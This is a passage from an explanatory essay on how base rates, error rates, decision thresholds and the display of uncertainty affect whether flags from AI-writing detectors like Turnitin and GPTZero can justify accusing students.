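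For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a system that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which is a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be good for most detectors of AI text, only about 2% of alarms are real. If the log is grouped into 100,000 events of 10 records each, the security officer at that rate gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

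Catching more intrusions barely improves precision. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the true-positive rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces it to 2%. This is because a true-positive rate that is already 50% can at most double, whereas a false-positive rate can vary by a factor of a thousand. A developer with a very rare target should therefore usually reduce false alarms first, at least if a person has to look at every flag.

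Axelsson also worried about how the security officer would respond to false alarms. There were no experiments on security officers at the time, but studies of operators in power stations, steel mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. An officer who gets 100 false alarms a day could in principle investigate them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore them. Axelsson also predicted that the problem would grow, because faster computers produce more log records while intrusions don't increase at the same rate. The same imbalance between ordinary records and rare events affects monitors that look for misbehaviour in the logs of AI systems.

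These percentages depend on what counts as one item. Axelsson's intrusions are extremely rare as a share of records, but every day contains one or two. A published false-positive rate is hard to use without knowing whether it applies to sentences, documents, messages or whole days of activity.

### Rates turned backwards in official documents

Guidance for the people who judge students sometimes wrongly presents the false-positive rate as the share of flags that are false. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy.

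The University of Liverpool's guidance, discussed earlier, equates a 1% false-positive rate with 1 false claim in every 100. If Turnitin catches 85% of AI documents, its likelihood ratio is 85. For 99 of every 100 flags to be correct, the odds before the flag would have to be 99 to 85, meaning that AI had written about 54% of all the documents submitted. If AI had written 5% of them, about 18 flags in 100 would be false.

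Turnitin, which makes the detector, wrote something similar in a May 2023 post by its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli (Turnitin, 2023). The post gave two error rates. The rate for whole documents was "less than 1%" where the software reported more than 20% AI writing, and Turnitin correctly explained this as up to one in every 100 human-written documents being wrongly flagged. The rate for sentences was about 4%. Turnitin first described this as the chance that the software highlights a sentence when a human wrote it, which is a false-positive rate. It then told educators that when the software highlights a sentence, "there is ~4% chance that the sentence is human-written", which is a different quantity.

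The share of human sentences that the software highlights can differ greatly from the share of highlighted sentences that are human. Suppose the software highlights 4% of human sentences and 90% of AI sentences in a document of 100 sentences. If 50 are AI-written, it highlights 45 AI sentences and 2 human ones, so about 4% of the highlighted sentences are human. If only 10 are AI-written, it highlights 9 AI sentences and an average of 3.6 human ones, so about 29% are human. If a student wrote the whole document without AI, every highlighted sentence is human, and this is when an instructor most needs the number to be right.

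It is unclear which of the two quantities Turnitin measured. According to the post, 54% of wrongly highlighted sentences are right next to real AI writing, so many of these errors are misplaced boundaries in documents that do contain AI text. Such errors are less serious than a false flag on an honest essay, but an instructor who treats each highlighted sentence as 96% certain to be AI-written will still be wrong most often about the students who used the least AI.

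### Estimating a base rate nobody has measured

No university knows what share of its essays are AI-written, but it does know what share its detector flags. If $q$ is the flag rate, $t$ the true-positive rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the unknown base rate, the flags consist of those on real targets and those on innocent items:

$$q = \pi t + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

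Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Turnitin's post has the numbers for a rough estimate. By May 14, 2023, its detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and had reported more than 20% AI writing in 9.6% of them, or about 3.7 million. The post gives no true-positive rate. A plausible assumption is 85%, close to the 84.2% from company tests that the University of Melbourne reports. With a false-positive rate of 1%,

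$$\pi = \frac{0.096 - 0.01}{0.85 - 0.01} \approx 0.10.$$

By this estimate, about 10% of the papers were AI-written and about 91% of the flags were correct. The other 9% of flags fell on about 346,000 human-written papers. The main difference from the Cardiff cameras, which had a false-positive rate of about 1.4%, is that AI-written papers were far more common than people on a watchlist.

The estimate is only as good as the rates that go into it, as the next table shows for the same 38.5 million papers.

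| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed true-positive rate | Base rate | Precision | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85% | 11% | 95% | 172,000 |
| 1% | 85% | 10% | 91% | 346,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 18% | 91% | 317,000 |
| 4% | 85% | 7% | 61% | 1,430,000 |

Precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate and hardly at all on the true-positive rate, which had to be guessed. Turnitin's "less than 1%" comes from a test of 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. That is a large sample, so the 4% row is probably too pessimistic for papers of that kind. But the company said real-world use was giving different results from its laboratory. It had also found more false positives among documents scoring below 20%. Higher Ed Dive noted that it did not disclose how many, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation for those documents.

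A university can limit the possible share of false flags without knowing the true-positive rate or the base rate. That share is $(1-\pi)f/q$, which can never exceed $f/q$, the false-positive rate divided by the flag rate. For Turnitin in 2023, the limit is 1% divided by 9.6%, or about 10%. In a department where the detector flags only 2% of essays, a false-positive rate of 1% means that up to half of the flags may be false. A university could calculate this limit for each department from its own records, provided there are enough essays. In a class of 30, a single flag is 3.3% of the essays, and chance alone could explain it. A flag rate below the assumed false-positive rate gives a negative estimate of the base rate, a sign that the assumed rate is wrong for those essays or that there are too few of them.

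The Turnitin volumes come from the first weeks of its detector, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, so they don't show how much students use AI now. The company has also changed the model several times since. If 30% of essays were AI-written, and the detector still flagged 85% of those and 1% of honest students' essays, precision would rise to 97% with no improvement in the software, but an honest student's chance of being flagged would stay the same.

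Turnitin's 9.6% also includes assignments in which the instructor had allowed or required AI, and the company did not try to separate them. The precision of a flag as evidence of *misconduct* was therefore lower than 91%, and how much lower depends on how much of the AI use instructors had permitted.

The same score from the same detector is therefore stronger evidence in a course where many students use AI than in one where few do, and an honest student could fairly object to being judged by the conduct of classmates. Courts share some of this concern, and Bar-Hillel notes that they often exclude base rates as irrelevant to the case in front of them, sometimes for sound reasons and sometimes because of the same fallacy as in the cab problem. A university could accept the objection when it judges a particular student and still use the base rate to decide what a flag can justify. Where half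 of the flags are probably false, a flag may justify reading the essay again, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

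## Where to put the threshold

How probable a violation must be before an institution acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let $p$ be the probability that an essay is a real target, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the essay is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting the essay pass has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

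$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the university should act only when the probability of a violation is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. Both harms can be measured in any shared unit, because only their ratio affects the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that such harms can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as lost money.

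The same reasoning can justify acting against a case that is probably innocent. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by annoying an honest customer with a refusal. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the customer is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

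A detector has to supply enough evidence to lift the probability from the base rate to the threshold. In odds, with base rate $\pi$, it needs

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 81. Schnell's detector, with a ratio of 19, falls far short. A detector that flags 85% of AI essays and 1% of human ones has a ratio of 85, which is just enough.

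| False accusation compared with a miss | Act above | Ratio needed at 50% base rate | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 99 times as bad | 99% | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |

Precision is an average over all flagged essays, so a detector can meet a precision requirement overall even if its flags on essays that barely reached the threshold are correct less often than required.

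How harmful an error is also depends on what action the score triggers. If an unnecessary second reading is a quarter as bad as a missed violation, an instructor should reread any essay with more than a 20% probability of being a violation. At a base rate of 10%, a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 is enough to reach that threshold.

### Standards of proof and the price of a mistake

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual standard in civil courts, "more likely than not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how some legal theorists also treat the other standards as probability thresholds. They put "clear and convincing evidence" at perhaps 75% to 80%, which implies that a wrongful finding is three or four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A threshold of 95% for "beyond a reasonable doubt" implies that it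 is 19 times as bad.

William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) argues that a court using this threshold does not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. The ratio also depends on how likely the accused people are to be guilty. Suppose a university uses a 90% threshold and its probabilities are accurate. If 100 students each have a 95% probability of guilt, it finds against all of them, including about 5 who are innocent. If each has an 85% probability, it clears all of them, including about 85 who are guilty.

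Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, tries to derive the harm of a false accusation from the punishment, which answers the common objection that nobody can put a number on it. If a wrongful conviction is $s$ times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is $s/(s+1)$, and $s$ grows with the severity of the sentence. In Günther's illustration, $s$ is the number of years in prison divided by three, so a 30-year sentence for murder gives $s = 10$ and a threshold of 91%. On the same scale, the Dutch maximum for shoplifting, four years and a fine, gives about 57%.

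However, the scale is arbitrary. With one unit per year instead of one per three years, the murder threshold rises to 97% and the shoplifting threshold to about 80%. Günther's approach therefore supports the order of the thresholds much better than their exact values. A university could demand more certainty for an expulsion than for a compulsory workshop without claiming to know exactly how much harm either penalty does when imposed wrongly. Legal theorists disagree, though, about whether standards of proof should vary in this way.

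Every threshold $t$ on a calibrated score implies that a false positive is $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as a miss, even if the institution never chose that ratio. An instructor who reports every essay that is more likely than not to break the rules treats a false accusation and a miss as equally bad. One who reports only essays with at least a 98% chance of breaking the rules treats a false accusation as 49 times as bad as a miss.

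Other objections are more fundamental. In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned that formulas and decimal points would lead jurors to see their task as mechanical. Some philosophers hold that no probability, however high, is enough for a verdict, and the legal theorist Alex Stein argues that the evidence must also survive scrutiny specific to the individual. Stein's argument matters for detectors because their scores rest on how other people and AI models write. A university could accept it and still use the cost rule as a minimum, so that a case below the threshold fails and a case above it still needs evidence about the student.

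### Capping false alarms

An institution that can't agree on costs can instead decide how many innocent people it is willing to flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call this limit a *policy cap*. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* summarizes the procedure. The institution chooses the highest false-positive rate it will accept, finds the threshold that keeps the detector within that rate, and then checks whether it can tolerate the number of misses at that threshold.

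A cap on the false-positive rate is easier to compare across detectors than a threshold is. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a table from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of AI text. At a threshold of 0.5, false-positive rates in the table range from 0% for Binoculars to 99.3% for GLTR. At 0.95, GLTR's rate falls to 0.05%, but a third detector, LLMDet, still flags 75% of human texts.

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. They had four AI models write matching passages. The table gives the share of AI passages each detector missed under three caps, with the range across the four models.

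| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

On this sample, GPTZero catches nearly all AI text if false positives are capped at 1% and none if they are capped at 0.5%, because its scores cluster at the ends of the scale. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages apparently score so close to the maximum that a threshold high enough to clear them would flag nothing at all.

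Testing a strict cap also takes a lot of human text. Jabarian and Imas included a cap of 0.01%, but their sample had only 1,992 human passages, so a single false positive produces a rate of 0.05%. Pangram made one such mistake under that cap and therefore exceeded it fivefold. Even a detector that flagged none of the passages could plausibly have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

A cap on the false positive rate limits an honest student's risk of being flagged, regardless of how many classmates cheat. This partly answers the objection that using base rates is unfair. But a cap doesn't guarantee that flags are reliable, so the institution still has to estimate the base rate before deciding what to do with a flag.

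An institution also has to decide whether the cap applies to essays or to people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examined applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays. Almost no one could have used ChatGPT in the three admissions cycles from 2020 to 2022, so those cycles can be used to test for false positives. The table gives the range of yearly flag rates in those cycles and the share of 2025 applicants flagged under the same definition.

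| What counts as AI | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with an essay wrongly flagged | Applicants flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% | 60% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% | 72% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 76% |
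| Pangram "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 46% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63% |

The tenfold rise mentioned earlier compares GPTZero's strictest and loosest definitions by essay. Counted by applicant, the loosest definition flagged at least one essay from about one in 17 honest people. The researchers chose their main definition using the rate per applicant, and kept only the two definitions that averaged below 1%: GPTZero's "AI" with high confidence and Pangram's "AI". False flags also accumulate over a student's degree. If each of 40 honest essays independently had a 1% chance of a false flag, about a third of honest students would get at least one.

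Whether "Mixed" should count as AI depends on the rule the institution is enforcing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers. If a conference bans all AI use, a "Mixed" review breaks the rule, but Pangram labeled 74.7% of AI-polished human reviews "Human", and GPTZero labeled 10.5% that way. If the conference allows polishing, treating "Mixed" as human gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt. Even so, the detectors would penalize too many reviewers who had followed the rule, according to the study.

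### Leaving some cases undecided

A single threshold forces a decision on every item, including those near the line. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a system should leave an item undecided. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for a penalty of 1 for either error and a smaller penalty $c$, below 0.5, for leaving an item undecided. If $p$ is the probability that yes is correct, the system should return yes when $p > 1-c$, return no when $p < c$, and leave the item undecided in between. With $c = 0.2$, it returns yes above 80% and no below 20%.

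Unequal costs shift the band. Let $C_R$ be the cost of sending a case to a reviewer, and assume that the review reaches the right answer. A finding of guilt is cheaper than a review when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < C_R$, and clearing the student is cheaper when $p\,C_{FN} < C_R$. The two thresholds are therefore

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-\frac{C_R}{C_{FP}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{lower}} = \frac{C_R}{C_{FN}}.$$

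If a university weights the harm of a false accusation at 9, a miss at 1 and a review at 0.5, it should clear students who score below 50%, find against those above 94%, and review the rest. If the weight for a review rises to 0.9, both thresholds move to 90% and the review band disappears. The worse a false accusation is, the closer the upper threshold gets to 100%. A university that never accepts a score as sufficient evidence, which is the rule Liverpool gives its markers, has in effect set the upper threshold above any possible score. It can use scores to clear essays or refer them for review, but not to find against students.

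*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is hard to apply in practice because it needs exact probabilities and institutions usually don't know their error costs. The paper proposes choosing two points on the ROC curve while limiting the share of cases left undecided. This suits an office that knows how many files it can review in a term better than it knows its error costs. Leaving more cases undecided reduces errors among the automatic decisions but gives reviewers more work.

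The band also has to cover the scores where doubtful cases fall. Few of the texts that Karr and colleagues tested scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so a band there would have sent few of them to review. GPTZero's "Mixed" label means that a text contains both human and AI writing, so it is not an undecided band.

A classifier may also need to abstain when an item is unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes ambiguous items, which lie between two classes, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. A detector trained on English essays might wrongly give a high score to a set of laboratory instructions. Abstaining on middle scores would not catch this error, so the software needs a separate check for unfamiliar text.

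### Setting the threshold from local essays

Vendors' error rates usually describe untouched human text, but many courses allow some help from AI. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had the AI model Llama 2 make "extremely minor" edits to human texts. The detector GPTZero flagged 65% of the edited texts, and Pangram flagged 43%. Other models' edits may cause fewer flags, because Llama 2's edits produced the highest rate of the five models compared on a third detector, GLTR. Still, each of the five raised GLTR's rate from 7% to at least 34%.

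*Conformal prediction* offers a way to set the threshold from examples of work that follows the local rules. An instructor collects $n$ such essays and runs the detector on each. For a new essay, the instructor counts how many of them, $k$, show at least as strong an AI signal, and calculates

$$u = \frac{1+k}{n+1}.$$

The instructor flags the new essay if $u$ is at most the chosen false-positive rate $\alpha$. With 99 past essays and $\alpha = 5\%$, the instructor flags it only if four or fewer of them have a signal at least as strong. If the new essay also follows the rules and comes from the same kind of student and assignment, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so its chance of being in the top five is 5%. The method needs no estimate of costs, no calibrated probabilities and no examples of cheating. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies it to ordinary detectors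 of AI text, using human-written examples.

*Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why the examples used to set a threshold should include work done with permitted help. The paper tests a detector for *watermarks*, which are statistical patterns that an AI model builds into its choice of words. The detector calculates the probability that human text would show a pattern at least as strong by chance, and a natural threshold is to flag any essay for which this probability is below 5%. In a test on 200 essays by non-native speakers, this threshold flagged 4% of the originals and 25.5% of the same essays after an AI model had corrected only their spelling and grammar. In a course that permits such corrections, it would therefore flag about a quarter of the honest students who use them, instead of the intended 5%.

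The conformal method largely fixed this in their simulation. With 50 grammar-corrected essays as the reference, it flagged 4.7% of 1,024 other grammar-corrected essays on the same topic. It caught nearly all essays that the AI had expanded and completed, even with 30 reference essays. But when grammar correction was allowed and the AI had also repaired awkward sentences, it caught fewer than half of the clear violations with 30 reference essays, and the rate remained low with more. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the underlying problem that forbidden essays resemble allowed ones more closely as a course permits more help.

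In small classes, the method may have too few reference essays to flag anything. With $n$ reference essays, the lowest possible value of $u$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% false-positive rate requires at least 19 reference essays and a 1% rate at least 99. Xie and colleagues cite data suggesting that about a quarter of American college courses have fewer than ten students. For such courses, they propose pooling essays from related assignments. Pooling controlled false positives but caught fewer violations when the pool was small.

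The guarantee also applies to the pool as a whole, not to each group in it. When Xie and colleagues combined 385 essays by native speakers with five by non-native speakers, the false-positive rate for non-native speakers was 12.7% instead of the intended 5%. The AI had corrected more in their essays and so left a stronger watermark. Giving more weight to the scores typical of non-native speakers reduced the rate to between 6.4% and 9.7%, depending on how the researchers estimated the weights. Using 30 essays, all by non-native speakers, lowered it to 3.4%.

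These experiments used small AI models and a single round of editing, whereas students may revise with an AI model many times. Watermark detection also works only if the student's AI model adds a watermark, and many don't. The calculation works with any score, so an instructor could apply it to an ordinary detector, but would still need comparable essays.

### Who chooses

The vendor often chooses the threshold. Turnitin sets the threshold for each sentence and decides which percentages to hide. Jabarian and Imas report that the commercial detectors they tested don't disclose their internal thresholds through their APIs, although users can apply their own cutoffs to the scores. Researchers sometimes accept the vendor's choice too. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* chose thresholds for its own detectors but used a commercial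 product's verdict as supplied.

A threshold that someone describes as "optimal" may serve a purpose very different from the institution's. One common method maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's J. This minimizes expected cost only if

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

At a base rate of 10%, this method treats a false accusation as one-ninth as bad as a miss, the reverse of the ratio in the earlier example. Jabarian and Imas use it to compare detectors on equal terms, which is reasonable, but a disciplinary office should not copy the resulting thresholds. The thresholds also vary widely by type of text. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

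Administrators can overrule the vendor. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, which had the same effect as setting a threshold no essay could reach. On large platforms, the threshold is company policy, and Meta announced in January 2025 that its systems would need more confidence before removing posts. At a university without a central rule, each instructor decides what score is worth pursuing, so a score of 40% may lead to an accusation in one course but not in another. Looking at the whole class's scores doesn't necessarily help. Xie and colleagues plot the scores of 100 simulated submissions, half of them within the rules, and invite readers to pick a cutoff before seeing which are which. The two groups' scores overlap, so no cutoff separates them completely.

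A university with an archive of essays from before ChatGPT can test a vendor's default threshold by measuring how many of them the detector flags, as the admissions researchers did. It should prepare the old essays exactly as it prepares new ones. Removing page headers and essay questions from the researchers' files changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. If the university now permits grammar correction, it also needs to run the old essays through an approved grammar tool before the test.

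## How uncertainty is shown to the person who decides

Instructors see only what the software displays, which rarely includes the threshold or the error rates. Suppose a detector flags 85% of AI-written essays and 1% of human ones. The university estimates that AI wrote 5% of the essays in a course, though the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If the detector flags an essay, the software could present the result in any of these forms.

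| Form | What the instructor sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 82% probability of AI writing | The base rate behind the 82% |
| Coloured gauge | A needle in the red zone | Where red begins, and why |
| Words | "Likely AI-written" | How probable "likely" is |
| Range | 46% to 90% | Which end fits this course |
| Likelihood ratio | A flag is 85 times as probable for an AI essay as for a human one | The base rate |
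| No number | An asterisk | Almost everything |

Some deepfake detectors use a coloured gauge, which adds a second set of thresholds at the points where the colour changes. Colours can also mislead readers who assume they know what each one means. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view*, a blue icon means only that the software processed the file successfully, so essays scored at 25% and 100% are both blue.

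### Turnitin's asterisk

In May 2023, Turnitin put an asterisk beside scores below 20% to mark them as less reliable, after finding more false positives among documents in that range. The company had considered removing these scores, but educators objected that this would deprive them of information and the chance to use their academic judgment.

Turnitin stopped showing AI scores between 1% and 19%. Under the policy in its *2024 release notes* (2024), the report shows an asterisk instead and highlights no text. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide dates the change to July 8, 2024. The change applied only to new submissions, so an instructor comparing an old report with a new one might see 12% on the first and an asterisk on the second.

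The change makes it harder to accuse a student over a few sentences. A score of 12% looks as precise as one of 92%, and under the 2023 design the instructor had to know what the asterisk meant and take it seriously. The detector still makes the same mistakes, but the instructor sees fewer of them.

It also hides evidence that could help either side. If the software evaluates 100 sentences and labels 19 as AI, the instructor gets an asterisk and no highlighting. If it labels one more, the instructor gets "20%" and can look at all 20. In a long dissertation, 19% could be several pages of pasted text or a set of standard phrases that the instructor would have recognized as harmless. The instructor still learns that the software found something, because a score of 0% looks different from an asterisk, but can't check what.

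Turnitin also relies on general warnings. Since August 2025, it has blurred scores in the list of submissions until the instructor scrolls through a disclaimer and accepts it, according to the University of Bristol's *New Turnitin AI writing score column in the Assignment Inbox*. Instructors need to accept it only once, so someone who does so in August may have forgotten it by the time they see a 70% score in May.

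### Percentages and counts

Official guides disagree about what Turnitin's AI percentage means. UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide, written for instructors at the University of Wisconsin-Superior, says that a higher score means the submission is more likely to have been generated or altered by AI. It describes the score as an average over segments of text, whereas Turnitin defines it as a share of sentences. It also calls the score the opposite of Turnitin's plagiarism score, for which "a lower score is better", but a high score is suspicious in both cases. The guide does warn that the result is inconclusive.

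Psychologists have studied *natural frequencies* in detail as an alternative to percentages. These are counts from a single population, such as "of 590 flagged essays, 95 are AI-written". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that nobody can judge whether people can reason by Bayes' theorem without specifying how the numbers are presented to them. Counts make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate, so the reader only has to divide the correct flags by all flags.

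*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, in which 24% of participants solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The gain varies between groups. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* were correct 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies, while managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* improved from 20% to 39%. Diagrams can help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct when participants read the counts as text and 60% when they saw them on a branching diagram.

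Three-quarters of the participants in the meta-analysis still failed with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities, which they knew from school, and then failed at the harder calculation.

Wording also affects how well people interpret test results. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults on medical screening problems. In the first, 3.4% answered correctly when given probabilities, and 1.0% when given natural frequencies worded as in earlier studies. When the natural-frequency version made clear which group each number belonged to, and introduced the false positives with "in addition to those 95 people", 11.2% answered correctly. In the fifth experiment, the better wording raised the share from 2% to 21%. Since 87% of the people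 in that experiment solved an accompanying arithmetic problem, most of the difficulty probably lay in understanding the text.

The counts also have to come from a single population. A vendor could write that its detector flags "85 of 100 AI essays and 1 of 100 human essays", but these figures omit the base rate, just as percentages do. When Sirota and colleagues rescaled the counts in this way, only 4% of participants answered correctly, even with the improved wording, compared with 23% for natural frequencies.

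Participants in these experiments had a harder task than an instructor needs to face, because they had to work out the answer themselves. A university can do the calculation and print "85 of 104 flags are correct". The instructor then only has to take that figure into account, which is a different task from calculating it.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to classify 15 images, then showed them an AI's suggestion and let them change their answers. Participants saw no confidence figure, a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Only those who saw the frequency were more likely to adopt the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. Calibrating the percentage made no detectable difference, and no display significantly reduced the tendency to adopt wrong suggestions.

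This is weak evidence because only about a dozen people saw each display. The frequency message also differed from the percentage in content as well as format. At 72% confidence, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and that 51 of those calls would be correct. The second count is roughly the confidence squared, so it would be about 81 at 90% confidence and 36 at 60%. Participants who saw frequencies therefore saw a bigger contrast between strong and weak predictions, which may explain part of the effect.

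### Words and likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists often report a likelihood ratio with a word that describes its strength. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* gives a model statement in which the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if Mr Smith is the source than if his brother is. It calls this "strong" support and says the number should come first.

Other scales use the same words differently. In *Current state*, a review of how experts assess DNA that may have been transferred between people or objects, "strong support" starts at a ratio of 10,000. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* cites a scale from statistics on which ratios from 30 to 100 count as "very strong evidence". The detector in the opening example has a ratio of 85, which is very strong evidence on the statistical scale but far below strong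 support on the DNA scale.

A juror can misread such a scale by guessing which likelihood ratio a word stands for. *Current state* notes that people interpret the words differently, and that official guidance forbids working backwards from a word to a ratio. A juror can also commit the prosecutor's fallacy by taking "1,000 times more probable if Smith is the source" to mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that Smith is the source. If AI wrote 1% of essays, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 85 would leave a 46% chance that AI wrote the flagged essay, so "very strong evidence" would describe a flag that is more likely to be wrong than right.

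The words can also exaggerate the evidence. The facial identification study found that the ratios it measured were smaller than the phrases on published scales suggest, and that organizations had adopted those scales without published studies to validate them. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern about firearms examiners.

The DNA guide suggests a small table showing how the same ratio changes several starting odds. A university could do this for a detector by printing its precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which in the example would be 46%, 82% and 90%.

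### Ranges and trust

A vendor may fear that customers will trust it less if it admits uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read similar texts about tigers or global temperature.

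Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" considered the figure more uncertain than other readers did, but trusted it no less.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a statistic about COVID-19. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source, whereas a statement that only mentioned uncertainty could lower both.

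Turnitin's warning that its assessment "may not always be accurate" is vague. Instructors may be right to trust a detector less, but the warning applies equally to scores of 25% and 100%, so they can't tell from it how much to discount either one.

Ranges have a different weakness, because readers may pay little attention to their width. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and this hardly changed how uncertain participants thought the number was. An instructor might therefore respond to "46% to 90%" much as to "80% to 84%", even though the wider range means that most flags could be wrong. These studies measured trust in statistics, and none of the participants had to decide anything about another person.

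### Displayed confidence among clinicians

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 American healthcare professionals, most of them radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images in five rounds of ten. The participants worked alone in the first round and saw an AI's diagnosis in the second. From the third round on, they also saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible diagnosis. The AI's overall accuracy was 81%.

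The clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when they saw a confidence figure below 90% than when they saw none. The drops in trust and agreement were small, at 0.16 and 0.19 points on five-point scales. Confidence of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.169), but the paper's abstract says that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

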